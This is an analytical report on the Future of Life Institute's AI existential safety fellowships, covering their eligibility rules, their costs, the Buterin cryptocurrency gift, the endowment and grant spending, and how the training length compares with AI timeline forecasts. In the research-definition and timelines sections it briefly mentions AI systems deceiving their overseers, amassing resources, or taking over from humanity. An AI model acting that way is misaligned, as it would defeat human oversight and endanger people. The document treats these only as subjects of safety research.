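# The Future of Life Institute's AI Existential Safety Fellowships as Long-Term Bets

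## What the fellowships are and why their timing matters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. Since 2021 it has funded PhD students and postdoctoral researchers to study how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent one. Most of these awards are named after Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and whose 2021 gift supplies most of FLI's money. An award can pay for several years of training, and some forecasters expect AI to transform the world before a student who starts today would graduate.

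The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. According to its *Our mission*, FLI aims to guide powerful new technologies so that they help life flourish and do not cause disasters on a huge scale. It both campaigns and gives grants. FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, including $8.4 million on grantmaking and $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). Some of the grants pay for other people's advocacy, including $250,000 to Encode, a youth organisation that mobilises policymakers and the public on AI.

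FLI campaigns publicly and often targets the AI industry. In March 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a set of AI principles shared by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. In September, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but wrote that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). This campaigning affects would-be fellows directly, because a technical award comes with a promise about working for the companies that FLI criticises.

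FLI was funding AI safety long before it had fellows. It made 34 grants in 2015, in a programme that Elon Musk seeded, and ten more in 2018. The fellowships are a different kind of spending, because they pay for people to become researchers. FLI describes them in *Grantmaking work* as a way to "bolster the talent pipeline". There are three:

- The technical PhD fellowship is for students who plan to work on AI existential safety research, or who have already begun a PhD and would otherwise lack the money to work on it.
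- The technical postdoctoral fellowship is for researchers who already hold a doctorate and want to work on the same problems.
- The US-China AI governance PhD fellowship, which FLI launched in 2024, is for students of how the two countries could reduce the risks of their competition in AI.

All three fellowships are small. FLI names 17 PhD fellows and four postdoctoral fellows in the two technical programs, which are called the Buterin Fellowships, and five fellows in US-China governance. It took no applications for any of the three in autumn 2026.

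### What counts as AI existential safety research

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page defines AI existential safety research, and the same definition applies to the postdoctoral fellowship. FLI calls a catastrophe existential if it permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for instance by causing human extinction. The research can analyze the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and which research could make it less likely. It can also be technical work that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels.

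Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI system, qualifies, for example, but only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system might behave catastrophically in situations unlike those in which they have observed it. Another example is research on giving AI systems objectives that do not encourage them to deceive their human overseers or amass large amounts of resources.

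Research on keeping self-driving cars from colliding does not qualify by itself. FLI calls such work valuable but outside the scope of the fellowship, since a car crash is not an existential catastrophe. Improving generative models does not qualify by itself either, because it adds to the general competence of AI without necessarily making it safer. An applicant could still propose either kind of work as part of a coherent plan for applying the results to existential risk. Two people could therefore run much the same experiments and only one of them be eligible, depending on how each planned to use the results.

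Under this definition, much of the research FLI wants concerns "highly impactful AI technology", some of which nobody has built yet. That research reduces existential risk only if somebody applies it to those systems in time, whereas a better collision-avoidance system is useful as soon as a carmaker installs it.

On its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page, the Future of Life Institute asks for research on, among other things, how to prevent a race in which countries cut corners on safety. One suggested topic is whether arms control can work for military AI that looks the same as civilian AI. The results of this work depend on governments as well as engineers, so their timing is even harder to predict.

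### How long the training takes

A PhD is the standard qualification for a research career. The student learns a field's methods under a supervisor and writes a thesis of original research, and in computer science usually publishes papers along the way. Students who received computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting a doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. That figure excludes students who dropped out. FLI pays tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, so a typical American student would need a little more than the basic award. Several fellows are at Oxford, Cambridge or ETH Zurich, where the American median may not apply.

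A postdoc is a temporary research job that people take after the doctorate, usually before they look for a permanent post. The US National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation (2007) agreed to define a postdoctoral scholar as someone with a doctorate in a "temporary and defined period of mentored advanced training". The foundation's criteria, which the University of Texas at San Antonio reproduces in *Research Staff*, normally limit such an appointment to five to seven years. FLI's postdoctoral award lasts up to three. Someone who held both Buterin Fellowships in full, one after the other, would spend eight years in training funded by FLI.

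### Timelines, payoff and long-horizon bets

People who work on AI risk use "timelines" to mean estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most important intellectual work. Here, "short" timelines put that point within about five years. Definitions vary among forecasters. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord looks for the moment when AI changes civilisation, for example because it could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or because it has doubled the rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because most plans should produce results before it, and plans that come to fruition afterwards are likely to be seriously disrupted.

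The time to payoff is the delay between funding work and that work being able to reduce risk. This delay continues after publication. For example, a paper on detecting deception in AI systems starts to reduce risk when a developer, a regulator or another researcher can use it.

A long-horizon bet is spending whose benefit comes mostly after several years and is largely lost if the critical period comes sooner. FLI's endowment may also sit unspent for a decade, but it doesn't qualify, because FLI could draw on the money early if a crisis looked close. A half-finished PhD is much harder to put to use. The term is also unrelated to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. FLI denies any affiliation with longtermism in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the delays at issue here are five or ten years, well within one career.

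Training researchers seems to be a clear example of a long-term bet. Ord lists completing a PhD and training promising students in AI safety among the things that can have large benefits, but only after a number of years. Ord thinks quicker options would do more good than most of the list over the next three years alone.

The case for such investments was easier to make when the critical period seemed far away. In 2014 Ord argued that education is worth more the earlier it comes, because the student has more years to use it, while research on a specific danger gains from waiting, because people can see the danger more clearly when it is near. Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Five years of study would take up only a small part of the 25 to 35 years that remained. But Cotton-Barratt (2015),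 in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that if a risk arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so each piece of work finished in time counts for more. Since nobody knows when a risk will arrive, this is a reason to fund some research that can be useful soon, even if a distant date seems more likely.

### Three things that can be long or short

Calling a five-year fellowship "long-term" can mean that FLI has committed money for a long time, that the fellow will train for a long time, or that useful research will take a long time to appear. These are often true together, but any one can be true without the others.

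mmfli's *AI Existential Safety Fellowships* advertised the 2023 postdoctoral award as lasting three years, "subject to annual renewals based on satisfactory progress reports". A fellow may therefore plan for three years when FLI has firmly promised only the first.

How much training a fellowship supports depends on how far along the fellow is. Because FLI accepts people already in the middle of a PhD, an award may cover only the last year or two. Some new PhD students have also done research before they start. The class of 2026 includes Joie Zhang, whom FLI lists at the University of Washington. Zhang's website, written in the last year of a Princeton undergraduate degree, lists a paper on assessing the risks of AI agents that carry out cyberattacks.

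A fellow's research can become useful before their training ends or long afterwards. In 2023, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, all from FLI's class of 2022, published a paper with others on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Developers were already using the method, so the criticism could be useful immediately. But a mathematical framework for analysing advanced AI may go unused until someone builds the systems it describes, and a fellow who becomes a professor may do the most good through students who have not yet applied to university.

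FLI says on its *Fellowships* page that "it may take decades to complete" AI safety research, so it is prudent to start now. This is in tension with its *Frequently Asked Questions*, where it warns of a race to superintelligence and of "uncontrollable superintelligence tomorrow". If the research needs decades and superintelligence is only a few years away, starting now is not enough, and a funder would have to hope that some of the work is useful early or that somebody slows AI down. Besides making grants, FLI campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

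Of the three lengths, the wait for useful research is the one to compare with AI timelines. The length of the training affects that wait, because a fellow who is still learning will probably get less done. The length of FLI's commitment affects how easily FLI can change course when forecasts change. A five-year award isn't necessarily wasted if powerful AI arrives in four years, since the fellow may do useful work in the second year. Annual renewals let FLI stop funding a fellow but don't make the research arrive sooner, so they are no reason to worry less about short timelines.

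A student who applied for the technical PhD fellowship by the 21 November 2025 deadline and started in autumn 2026 would have five years of funding, lasting until 2031. At the American median pace, the student would graduate in mid-2032.

Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median year is 2030. Ord reads the forecast as giving a 28% chance that transformative AI comes during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance that it comes during the next, or 63% by January 2033. Ord's own median, for a somewhat different threshold, is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years.

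The award's value to AI safety depends on when AI arrives. If it arrives on Kokotajlo's median date, the student has three or four years to contribute, all as a trainee. If it arrives on Ord's, the student can contribute throughout the PhD and then for six or seven years as a trained researcher.

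## The 2021 cryptocurrency gift and what FLI has spent it on

In 2020 FLI had income of $482,479 and paid no salaries, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. One five-year PhD fellowship, at about $50,000 a year before tuition, would have cost more than half of that income. By the end of 2021 FLI had $537.1 million, almost all of it from Buterin's gift of a cryptocurrency he had been sent unsolicited.

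### How Buterin came to hold the tokens

Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people trade mainly because of an internet joke. Its creators sent Buterin half of the total supply to help promote it, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. The price soared until the tokens were worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected the bubble to burst, so he hurried to swap some of the SHIB for Ethereum's currency and donated the proceeds to several causes. He gave half of the remaining SHIB to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort in India, and the other half to FLI.

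Buterin expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million for its share, as the journalist Shaurya Malwa reported in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (2026). Few people were trading SHIB, so a large sale seemed likely to crash the price. FLI ended up raising at least 20 times as much as he had expected.

According to FLI's *Finances* page, the gift came without conditions and Buterin has no formal or informal role in FLI's decisions.

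### How much the gift was worth

Estimates of the gift range from about $500 million to $665.8 million, mostly because they measure different things. The highest, in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, is a nominal value, the number of tokens multiplied by a market price. FLI could not have sold all of its SHIB at that price, because large sales would have pushed the price down.

The nominal value also depended on the day. The Indian relief effort received as much SHIB as FLI did, yet in May 2021 it listed its cryptocurrency on its website as worth over $1 billion, according to Fortune (2021). Malwa's "$1 billion" instead covers all the philanthropy that the tokens paid for, only part of which went to FLI.

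FLI reported revenue of $549.5 million in its 2021 tax filing. This was its total income for the year after losses, not a valuation of the gift. It reported $670.5 million in contributions, which is the gift's nominal value plus about $4.7 million, presumably from other donors. It lost $123.6 million on sales of assets and earned $2.6 million from investments.

If the whole loss came from selling SHIB, FLI got about $542 million for the tokens. Buterin's figure is around $500 million, which may just be rounded. But if FLI still held some SHIB at the end of 2021, part of its large investment loss in 2022 would also have come from the gifted tokens, and Buterin's figure could be more accurate.

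### Where the money went in 2022

FLI began 2022 with $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* give the reasons:

| 2022 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 537.1 |
| Dividends, interest and donations | +4.4 |
| Grants to charitable organisations | −372.7 |
| FLI's own programmes | −5.1 |
| Management and general costs | −1.2 |
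| Loss on investments | −150.8 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 11.6 |

(The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The investment loss was 28% of what FLI had at the start of the year. About $90 million of it came from selling assets for less than their recorded value, and the rest came from a fall in the value of assets FLI still held. Both shares and cryptocurrencies fell sharply in 2022, but FLI's accounts give a single figure for all its investments, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from each.

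At least half of the $372.7 million in grants went to organisations that FLI had just set up. It gave $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation, according to the grant list in Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*. Kindora wrongly dates both grants to 2025. Lightcone reported receiving exactly the same amount in its tax filing for 2022, which Siviq reproduces, and Cause IQ records the Future of Life Foundation's $25.0 million under 2022.

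That leaves about $185 million of the 2022 grants unaccounted for. Kindora lists another $6.5 million for Lightcone, which may not be from that year, but it lists no other grants large enough to make up the difference. InfluenceWatch, citing FLI's entry in the EU lobbyist register, reports that most of Buterin's gift became an endowment. The two new foundations received only about a third of the $537.1 million, so some of the missing money probably went into the endowment as well.

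A smaller amount went into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at public charities. The donor gives the money away permanently but can keep advising the charity on which causes to support, often for years. Lightcone put $10 million into such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. FLI appears to have given the same foundation $10 million in 2021. Intellispect reports that FLI granted $13.37 million to three organisations that year, and three grants on Kindora's list add up to exactly that sum, including $10 million to the foundation for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". FLI may have meant that money for a donor-advised fund too, but the stated purpose doesn't confirm this.

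The large figure for 2022 grants overstates how much FLI gave to outside researchers and campaigners, because much of the money stayed under the control of the same few people. Lightcone's four board members in 2022, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, also sat on FLI's board.

### How the endowment works

Most of FLI's endowment is held outside FLI. At the end of 2022, Lightcone, which had no employees, held $147.7 million, with $129.5 million in publicly traded securities and most of the rest in hedge funds and private companies. A related organisation gives FLI money when it needs it.

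Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. All other donors together gave about $37,000. The auditors noted that one donor had supplied 99% of FLI's revenue. Such dependence would be alarming for most charities, but Lightcone is a foundation whose board includes FLI's executive director.

FLI also drew on the endowment in earlier years, in the form of donated investments. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* list $21.1 million in contributions for 2024, but its *Annual Report 2024* lists an income of only about $85,000. The difference is almost exactly the $21.05 million in donated investments, which FLI evidently counted as its own savings and not as income. The same was true in 2023, when donated investments came to $4.25 million.

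FLI therefore looks much poorer on paper than it is. At the end of 2025 it had net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending.

This arrangement lets FLI wait longer for results than a funder that has to raise money every year. If such a funder promises a student five years of support and its main donor leaves after two, it must find a new donor, take money from other projects or abandon the student partway through a PhD. It may also need something to show donors each year, which favours projects that finish quickly. FLI needs only its own board's approval to spend the money. It can also afford to refuse money from governments and from companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

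The drawback is that outsiders cannot easily stop the funding if the results are poor. Donors who disliked the fellowships could not end them by withholding next year's donation, so FLI's directors have to notice a failing programme themselves.

FLI was not spending in 2025 as if it wanted to preserve its endowment indefinitely. To spend $45.2 million every year forever at a 5% annual return, it would need about $900 million, which is more than even the nominal value of Buterin's gift. Kindora's profile of Lightcone shows $174.4 million, apparently its total assets in some later year. That would last just under four years at the 2025 rate if it earned nothing and nobody added to it, though the related bodies may well have other money.

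That could be a reasonable response to short timelines, since money left over after the critical period would do little to reduce the risk. It also means that FLI can fund a five-year fellowship but perhaps not several generations of fellows, unless it cuts other spending.

### What FLI has funded since the gift

In June 2021 the Future of Life Institute announced a $25 million grants programme to reduce existential risk. According to InfluenceWatch, FLI put part of the gift into its endowment and the rest into a multi-year programme of this kind. The grants that followed covered much more than AI.

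Besides the $10 million for the Silicon Valley foundation, FLI's 2021 grants were $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "improved truth-finding tools" and $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. Improve the News has since received at least two more grants, of $2.95 million and $2.1 million, according to Kindora. These bring its total to at least $8.3 million, far more than FLI has probably spent on all its fellows so far.

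In 2022 FLI announced $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war, and it made ten grants under that programme. This research concerned existential risk but did not have to involve AI. FLI also funded conservation. Kindora lists $1.1 million from FLI to help launch Wise Ancestors, a platform for protecting biodiversity.

The 2023 round was much closer to the fellowships in subject. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* page lists 16 grants, and at least six of them supported technical research on AI safety:

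- The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team was building tests of what advanced models can do, partly so that AI companies could make commitments based on the results.
- Redwood Research was working on ways to align AI that might still work on systems more capable than people.
- FAR AI took on safety projects that were too large for universities or too unprofitable for companies.
- Ought was studying how to supervise the steps of an AI system's reasoning and not only its answers.
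- The Center for AI Safety received general support.
- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received money for its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group.

These organisations already had researchers, so a grant could help them do more within months, while a new PhD student might need years to reach the same level. FLI was therefore funding both quick and slow ways to produce the same research.

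The 2023 round also paid for training outside FLI's own fellowships. Grants went to the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, which offered undergraduate courses, summer research and a postdoctoral fellowship, and to Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, which trained graduate students in AI policy. Most of the remaining grants went to forecasting, policy and public deliberation about AI.

In 2024 FLI ran two open grant competitions. One funded research on how AI might affect poverty, health, energy and climate. It drew over 100 proposals, ten of which won $15,000 each. The other funded six designs for international institutions to govern advanced AI, including a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Both offered small grants for papers that researchers could finish fairly soon.

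FLI's larger 2024 grants went to established organisations. The biggest it highlighted was $1.85 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research and tries to shape policy. The Federation of American Scientists got $1.5 million for an 18-month study of AI's effects on nuclear deterrence, biological security and other global issues. FLI gave smaller sums to a project on long-term political leadership, journalists reporting on AI's harms, Encode's youth campaigning, and an economist studying transformative AI.

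These six grants total about $4.2 million. None went to a group whose main work is technical research on AI systems, although FLI also took part in a funding round on hardware that could enforce rules about how people use AI chips.

FLI has made another 13 grants for work on how to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Such concentration is arguably an existential risk even if the AI does exactly what its owners want, since a small group could use the AI to take permanent control.

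The eight grants on the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page are different again. They include:

- an investigation of the AI industry and its relations with governments, meant to raise public awareness and influence regulation
- online videos and other content about AI risk from HITRECORD, a film and television company
- a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project
- a faith-based initiative in Utah on the ethical and spiritual questions that AI raises
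- the Talos Fellowship, which helps people to start careers in European AI policy.

FLI also gave general support to CARMA, which researches the risks of transformative AI and promotes its findings. But the 2025 list includes no group of technical laboratories comparable to the one in the 2023 round. The list is incomplete, because FLI made many of its 2025 grants through open competitions, and it gives no amounts. It is good evidence that FLI was paying for more public persuasion, but weak evidence of how much research FLI was funding.

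### How spending changed between 2024 and 2025

FLI's spending more than doubled in 2025, to $46.2 million. The audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 use nearly the same categories:

| | 2024, $ million | Share | 2025, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | 7.3 | 42% | 26.7 | 58% |
| Payroll | 3.6 | 20% | 5.0 | 11% |
| Marketing and communications | 1.9 | 11% | 5.8 | 13% |
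| Legal and professional fees | 2.0 | 12% | 4.4 | 9% |
| Contracts and awards | 1.2 | 7% | 2.0 | 4% |
| Travel and events | 0.9 | 5% | 1.7 | 4% |
| Other | 0.6 | 4% | 0.6 | 1% |
| Total | 17.4 | 100% | 46.2 | 100% |

Grants made up about two thirds of the increase. Spending on marketing and communications tripled, but its share of the total rose only slightly because other spending also grew.

FLI spent 49% of the 2024 total on grantmaking, 31% on policy work, and 12% on scientific education and outreach. The grantmaking share is higher than in the table because it includes contracts and awards. FLI's published breakdown for 2025 is by type of cost, so it doesn't show how much went to policy. Spending on salaries, professional fees and travel could all include policy work.

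There is also no figure for research in either year. The $26.7 million in grants paid for both research and campaigns. Treating all of it as research would therefore overstate research's share of spending and miss the advocacy that FLI funded beyond its marketing budget.

### Buterin's objection

In March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that the 2021 donation did not imply agreement with FLI's current politics. Buterin had supported FLI because of a roadmap that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. Buterin wrote that FLI had since turned to cultural and political action.

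Buterin also relayed FLI's explanation that its situation had changed since 2021 and that the arrival of AGI called for a different approach, one that could counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. This is partly an argument about timing. If AGI is close, a law that slows its development may do more good than research that will take ten years, so a funder that once preferred research could sensibly change its mind.

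Buterin does not think political campaigns are a safe substitute. He argued that large, well-funded campaigns can provoke a backlash and lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended this. One example was a rule requiring AI models and machines that make biological material to refuse dangerous requests. People could get around the refusals, and governments might then ban open-source AI or back a single approved company. Buterin prefers to build defensive technology, and had recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and systems that could improve privacy and cybersecurity.

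Buterin had raised these concerns with FLI several times before going public, according to CoinDesk (2026), but he was "heartened" by its research on the concentration of power and by that month's cross-party declaration of AI principles. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, was still promoting the declaration in April. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all fighting for the same thing.

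FLI's record partly supports Buterin's account. The 2021 to 2023 grants funded a great deal of research and covered a wide range of risks, while several of the 2025 grants paid for media or outreach to particular audiences. But FLI was already paying for advocacy on the EU's AI Act in 2021, so political work was not entirely new. It has also kept funding some research, including the work on power concentration that Buterin praised.

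FLI spent about $80 million in total from 2023 to 2025, on research and administration as well as advocacy. It spent hundreds of millions in only one year, 2022, when at least half of the grants were transfers to its own related bodies. CoinDesk therefore exaggerated the scale of the change when it wrote that FLI was "now deploying hundreds of millions of dollars" in ways that make Buterin uncomfortable.

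Buterin gave the money unconditionally, and FLI had already turned much of it into an endowment, so he could not take the money back or withhold the next instalment. This independence lets FLI wait many years for a fellow's research, and also spend the money on politics that its main donor dislikes.

### What share goes to the fellowships

The fellowships bear Buterin's name and are close to the research agenda he wanted to support, but they are a small part of FLI's spending. FLI does not publish their total cost. Fourteen PhD fellows at $50,000 each a year would cost $0.7 million before tuition, which is 2.6% of the $26.7 million that FLI granted in 2025 and 1.5% of everything it spent. FLI's marketing and communications budget was about eight times that estimate.

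This estimate is rough. Some of the fellows had finished by 2025, and a partner organisation may pay part of the bill, both of which would lower the cost to FLI. Tuition could raise it a lot, especially at private American universities, and the postdoctoral fellows would add more. FLI may also have recorded some payments under contracts and awards rather than grants. But even if tuition and the postdocs tripled the cost to $2.1 million, the fellowships would be under 5% of FLI's spending.

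The fellowships' share of FLI's grants has probably fallen because FLI's other spending has grown so fast. The same $0.7 million would have been almost 10% of the grants in 2024. FLI could have paid for many more fellows in 2025. Its grants grew by $19.5 million that year, which would have covered almost 400 fellows for a year, not counting tuition.

Spending only a small share of its money on the fellowships also limits what FLI can lose. If transformative AI arrives before most of the fellows can contribute, FLI will have lost a few million dollars, compared with the $150.8 million it lost on its investments in 2022. The fellows' own time could be the larger loss.

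FLI's accounts also show that it has formally committed little of the future spending. It records a grant as an expense as soon as it unconditionally promises to pay, even if the payments will be spread over several years. At the end of 2025, it had no long-term grants payable and owed only $43,000 in grants of any kind. This is consistent with the annual renewals, although another organization may have been paying some of the cost.

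## How an award is made, renewed and stopped

Students had to apply for a Buterin Fellowship most of a year before it began. PhD applications for the first round closed on 29 October 2021, for students starting in 2022, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). In the last round they closed on 21 November 2025, for a start the following autumn. Selection therefore adds at least nine months to the wait for results from the funded research.

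### Applying for a PhD award

New students apply for PhD places themselves, and FLI pays the award only if a programme accepts them, according to *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a call that existing fellows wrote. The student must also be working on AI existential safety and have an adviser who confirms that they will support that work.

Applicants who are already doing a PhD must explain in their research statement how the award would make their AI safety research possible, either because they have no other money to continue it or because they want to switch into the field. FLI is asking them what would happen without the grant. It does not ask new students the same question, so it has less assurance that an award changes what they study.

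FLI reimburses shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes that year. Since the fellowship depends on admission, this makes it more likely that a promising candidate can take it up. In the 2023 call, FLI also offered shortlisted applicants an information session about research groups that would suit someone working on AI existential safety, but its latest list of benefits does not include the session.

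A panel of 25 outside academics chose the first class (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). Almost 100 people from 18 countries had applied for the two technical fellowships (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*), and nine of them, about one in eleven, won awards. Interest in this kind of funding has probably grown since. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds PhD students to study how AI systems can cooperate, received 240 applications for 2026, 35% more than the year before (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*).

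FLI's definition of eligible research sets no limit on how long the results may take to become useful. A panel applying it could rank a theoretical project that might be useful in 15 years above an experiment that would help a developer next year.

### Supervisors and universities

If a PhD student has several advisers, all of them must confirm that they will support the research. First-year students need only one willing professor, because some departments have them try out several research groups before joining one. Anyone who later changes adviser needs a new confirmation to keep the award.

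The rule guards against a common problem in long awards. A student could win the money for safety research and then join a group whose professor wants papers on something else. But confirming takes the professor little effort and brings in a student whose salary somebody else pays, so some will agree without caring much about AI existential safety.

Postdocs must find a mentor at their host institution, normally a professor, who commits in writing to support their research. The mentor must also make sure the fellow has office space and a place in the local research community. A postdoc can be isolated without these, since postdocs have no classes or fellow students to join.

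The university may handle much of the paperwork. In the last round, FLI's postdoctoral deadline was 5 January 2026, but applicants at the University at Albany had an internal deadline of 19 December. The University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* explained that the university assigned each applicant a research administrator and managed the application through its own grants office.

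Applicants can come from any country and study in any country. FLI adjusts the stipend to local conditions outside the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

### What changed between 2021 and the last round

In September 2021, the Center for Human-Compatible AI described the PhD fellowship as open only to people starting their PhD in 2022. By the time FLI announced its first class, existing students with no other funding could also qualify. This early change was the biggest, and it shortened the training that some awards pay for.

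The stipends have not changed since 2021, when FLI offered PhD students $40,000 a year and postdocs $80,000. Two of the first fellows, Chen and Jin, quoted the same amounts when they advertised the 2023 awards, and FLI still offered them in the last round. Inflation has reduced the value of both stipends.

FLI moved the postdoctoral deadline from early November to early January, which gave applicants two more months to find a mentor. It also added the employment pledge, a promise to give away half of one's pay after joining certain AI companies.

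By the last round, FLI was running both technical fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, a related nonprofit. FLI does not explain on its fellowship pages how the two organizations split the cost. According to FLI's accounts, the foundation owed it $163,034 at the end of 2025 for payroll and other expenses FLI had paid on its behalf, but these may have had nothing to do with the fellows.

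### The US-China governance fellowship

The Future of Life Institute posted the page for its third fellowship, in US-China AI governance, on 9 September 2024. The fellowship has no postdoctoral version. It provides the same funding as the technical PhD fellowship: tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 stipend, a $10,000 research fund and reimbursement of application fees.

The research is mostly social science. Fellows can study which institutions, such as treaties, technical standards or informal "soft law" agreements, would suit cooperation between the two countries. They can also study how third countries could reduce the risks of the competition. The Future of Life Institute also suggests studying older technologies for lessons. It cites a finding that contacts between scientists in different countries played an important part in whether the United States shared nuclear safety technology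 with its rivals.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* describes a project that carries the fellowship's name and compares how the United States, China and other states seek status and legitimacy through AI. Negotiators might be able to use such findings, but the findings alone do not make any AI system safer.

FLI includes the employment pledge on its pages for both technical fellowships but not on the page for the governance fellowship. The University of Vienna advertised the governance award as the "Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in US-China AI governance collaboration", but FLI now omits Buterin's name from both the title and the page.

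### How many fellows there are

FLI has named 26 fellows in all:

| Class | Technical PhD | Technical postdoc | US-China governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 5 |

The first class, which Jones announced in 2022, was by far the largest. FLI still lists all nine of its members, including those who have moved on.

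The later figures are less certain because of one fellow, Yawen Duan. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) list put Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge, but the latest version puts Duan in the class of 2026 at Oxford. This could be a second award, a delayed start or a correction. If Duan began in 2023, that class had three PhD students and FLI added only two new ones for 2026.

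The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists no postdocs after 2024, although FLI kept taking applications until January 2026. FLI may have made awards that it has not yet listed. If it has not, the technical programme now supports only PhD students, who need more time to train. Governance students made up half of the ten fellows named for 2025 and 2026.

A lack of money is unlikely to explain the small classes, given how fast FLI's other grants were growing.

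### What an award costs

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now lists a "$10,000 fund" for research expenses such as travel and computing, but it is not obvious from its latest pages whether fellows get this every year or only once. For the PhD fellowship, the evidence favours a yearly payment. The 2021 announcement gave the amount as $10,000 a year, and Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, which advertised the last round, included the fund in what FLI's "annual funding" covers. For the postdoctoral fellowship, only the 2021 announcement is explicit that the payment is yearly.

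| | PhD | Postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend per year | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Research fund per year | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Length | 5 years | 3 years |
| Total before tuition | $250,000 | $270,000 |
| Total if FLI pays the research fund only once | $210,000 | $250,000 |

The two awards cost nearly the same in total before tuition, which could easily make the PhD award more expensive. Per year, a postdoc costs 80% more than a PhD student before tuition. The postdoc award pays for three years of somebody who can already do independent research, and the PhD award pays for five years of somebody who is learning to. FLI has named more than four PhD students for every postdoc.

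Five of the eight PhD fellows in FLI's first class also held fellowships from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The two organisations split the cost of these five fellows equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The split would have saved FLI $625,000 over five years, not counting tuition. (*Open Phil AI Fellowship* calls the five "postdoctoral" fellows, but they were all PhD students.)

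Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $1.84 million over five years, including tuition, on its 2022 class of 11 fellows. Counting the five shared fellows as half each, that is about $216,000 per fellow. This is less than FLI's $250,000, which excludes tuition, probably in part because some of the students were well into their studies, including one in the fifth year of a PhD. FLI also accepts students partway through, so its average cost per fellow may also be below the full amount.

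If all 21 technical fellows took their full awards, and Open Philanthropy paid its half for the five whose awards it shares, FLI would spend about $4.7 million before tuition. That is less than a fifth of the $25 million grants programme that began with the fellowships. The five governance fellows would bring the total to about $6 million, spread over roughly a decade.

### The yearly progress report

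PhD fellows must send FLI a progress report of about one page by 1 July each year to show that they are still eligible. Being eligible presumably means that they are still enrolled and working on AI existential safety, with an adviser who supports the work.

The rule for postdocs is stricter, at least on paper. In the last round, FLI still required a satisfactory report each year before renewing their funding, according to ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. A postdoc could therefore lose the award for making too little progress, whereas a PhD student could still be eligible even if all their experiments had failed.

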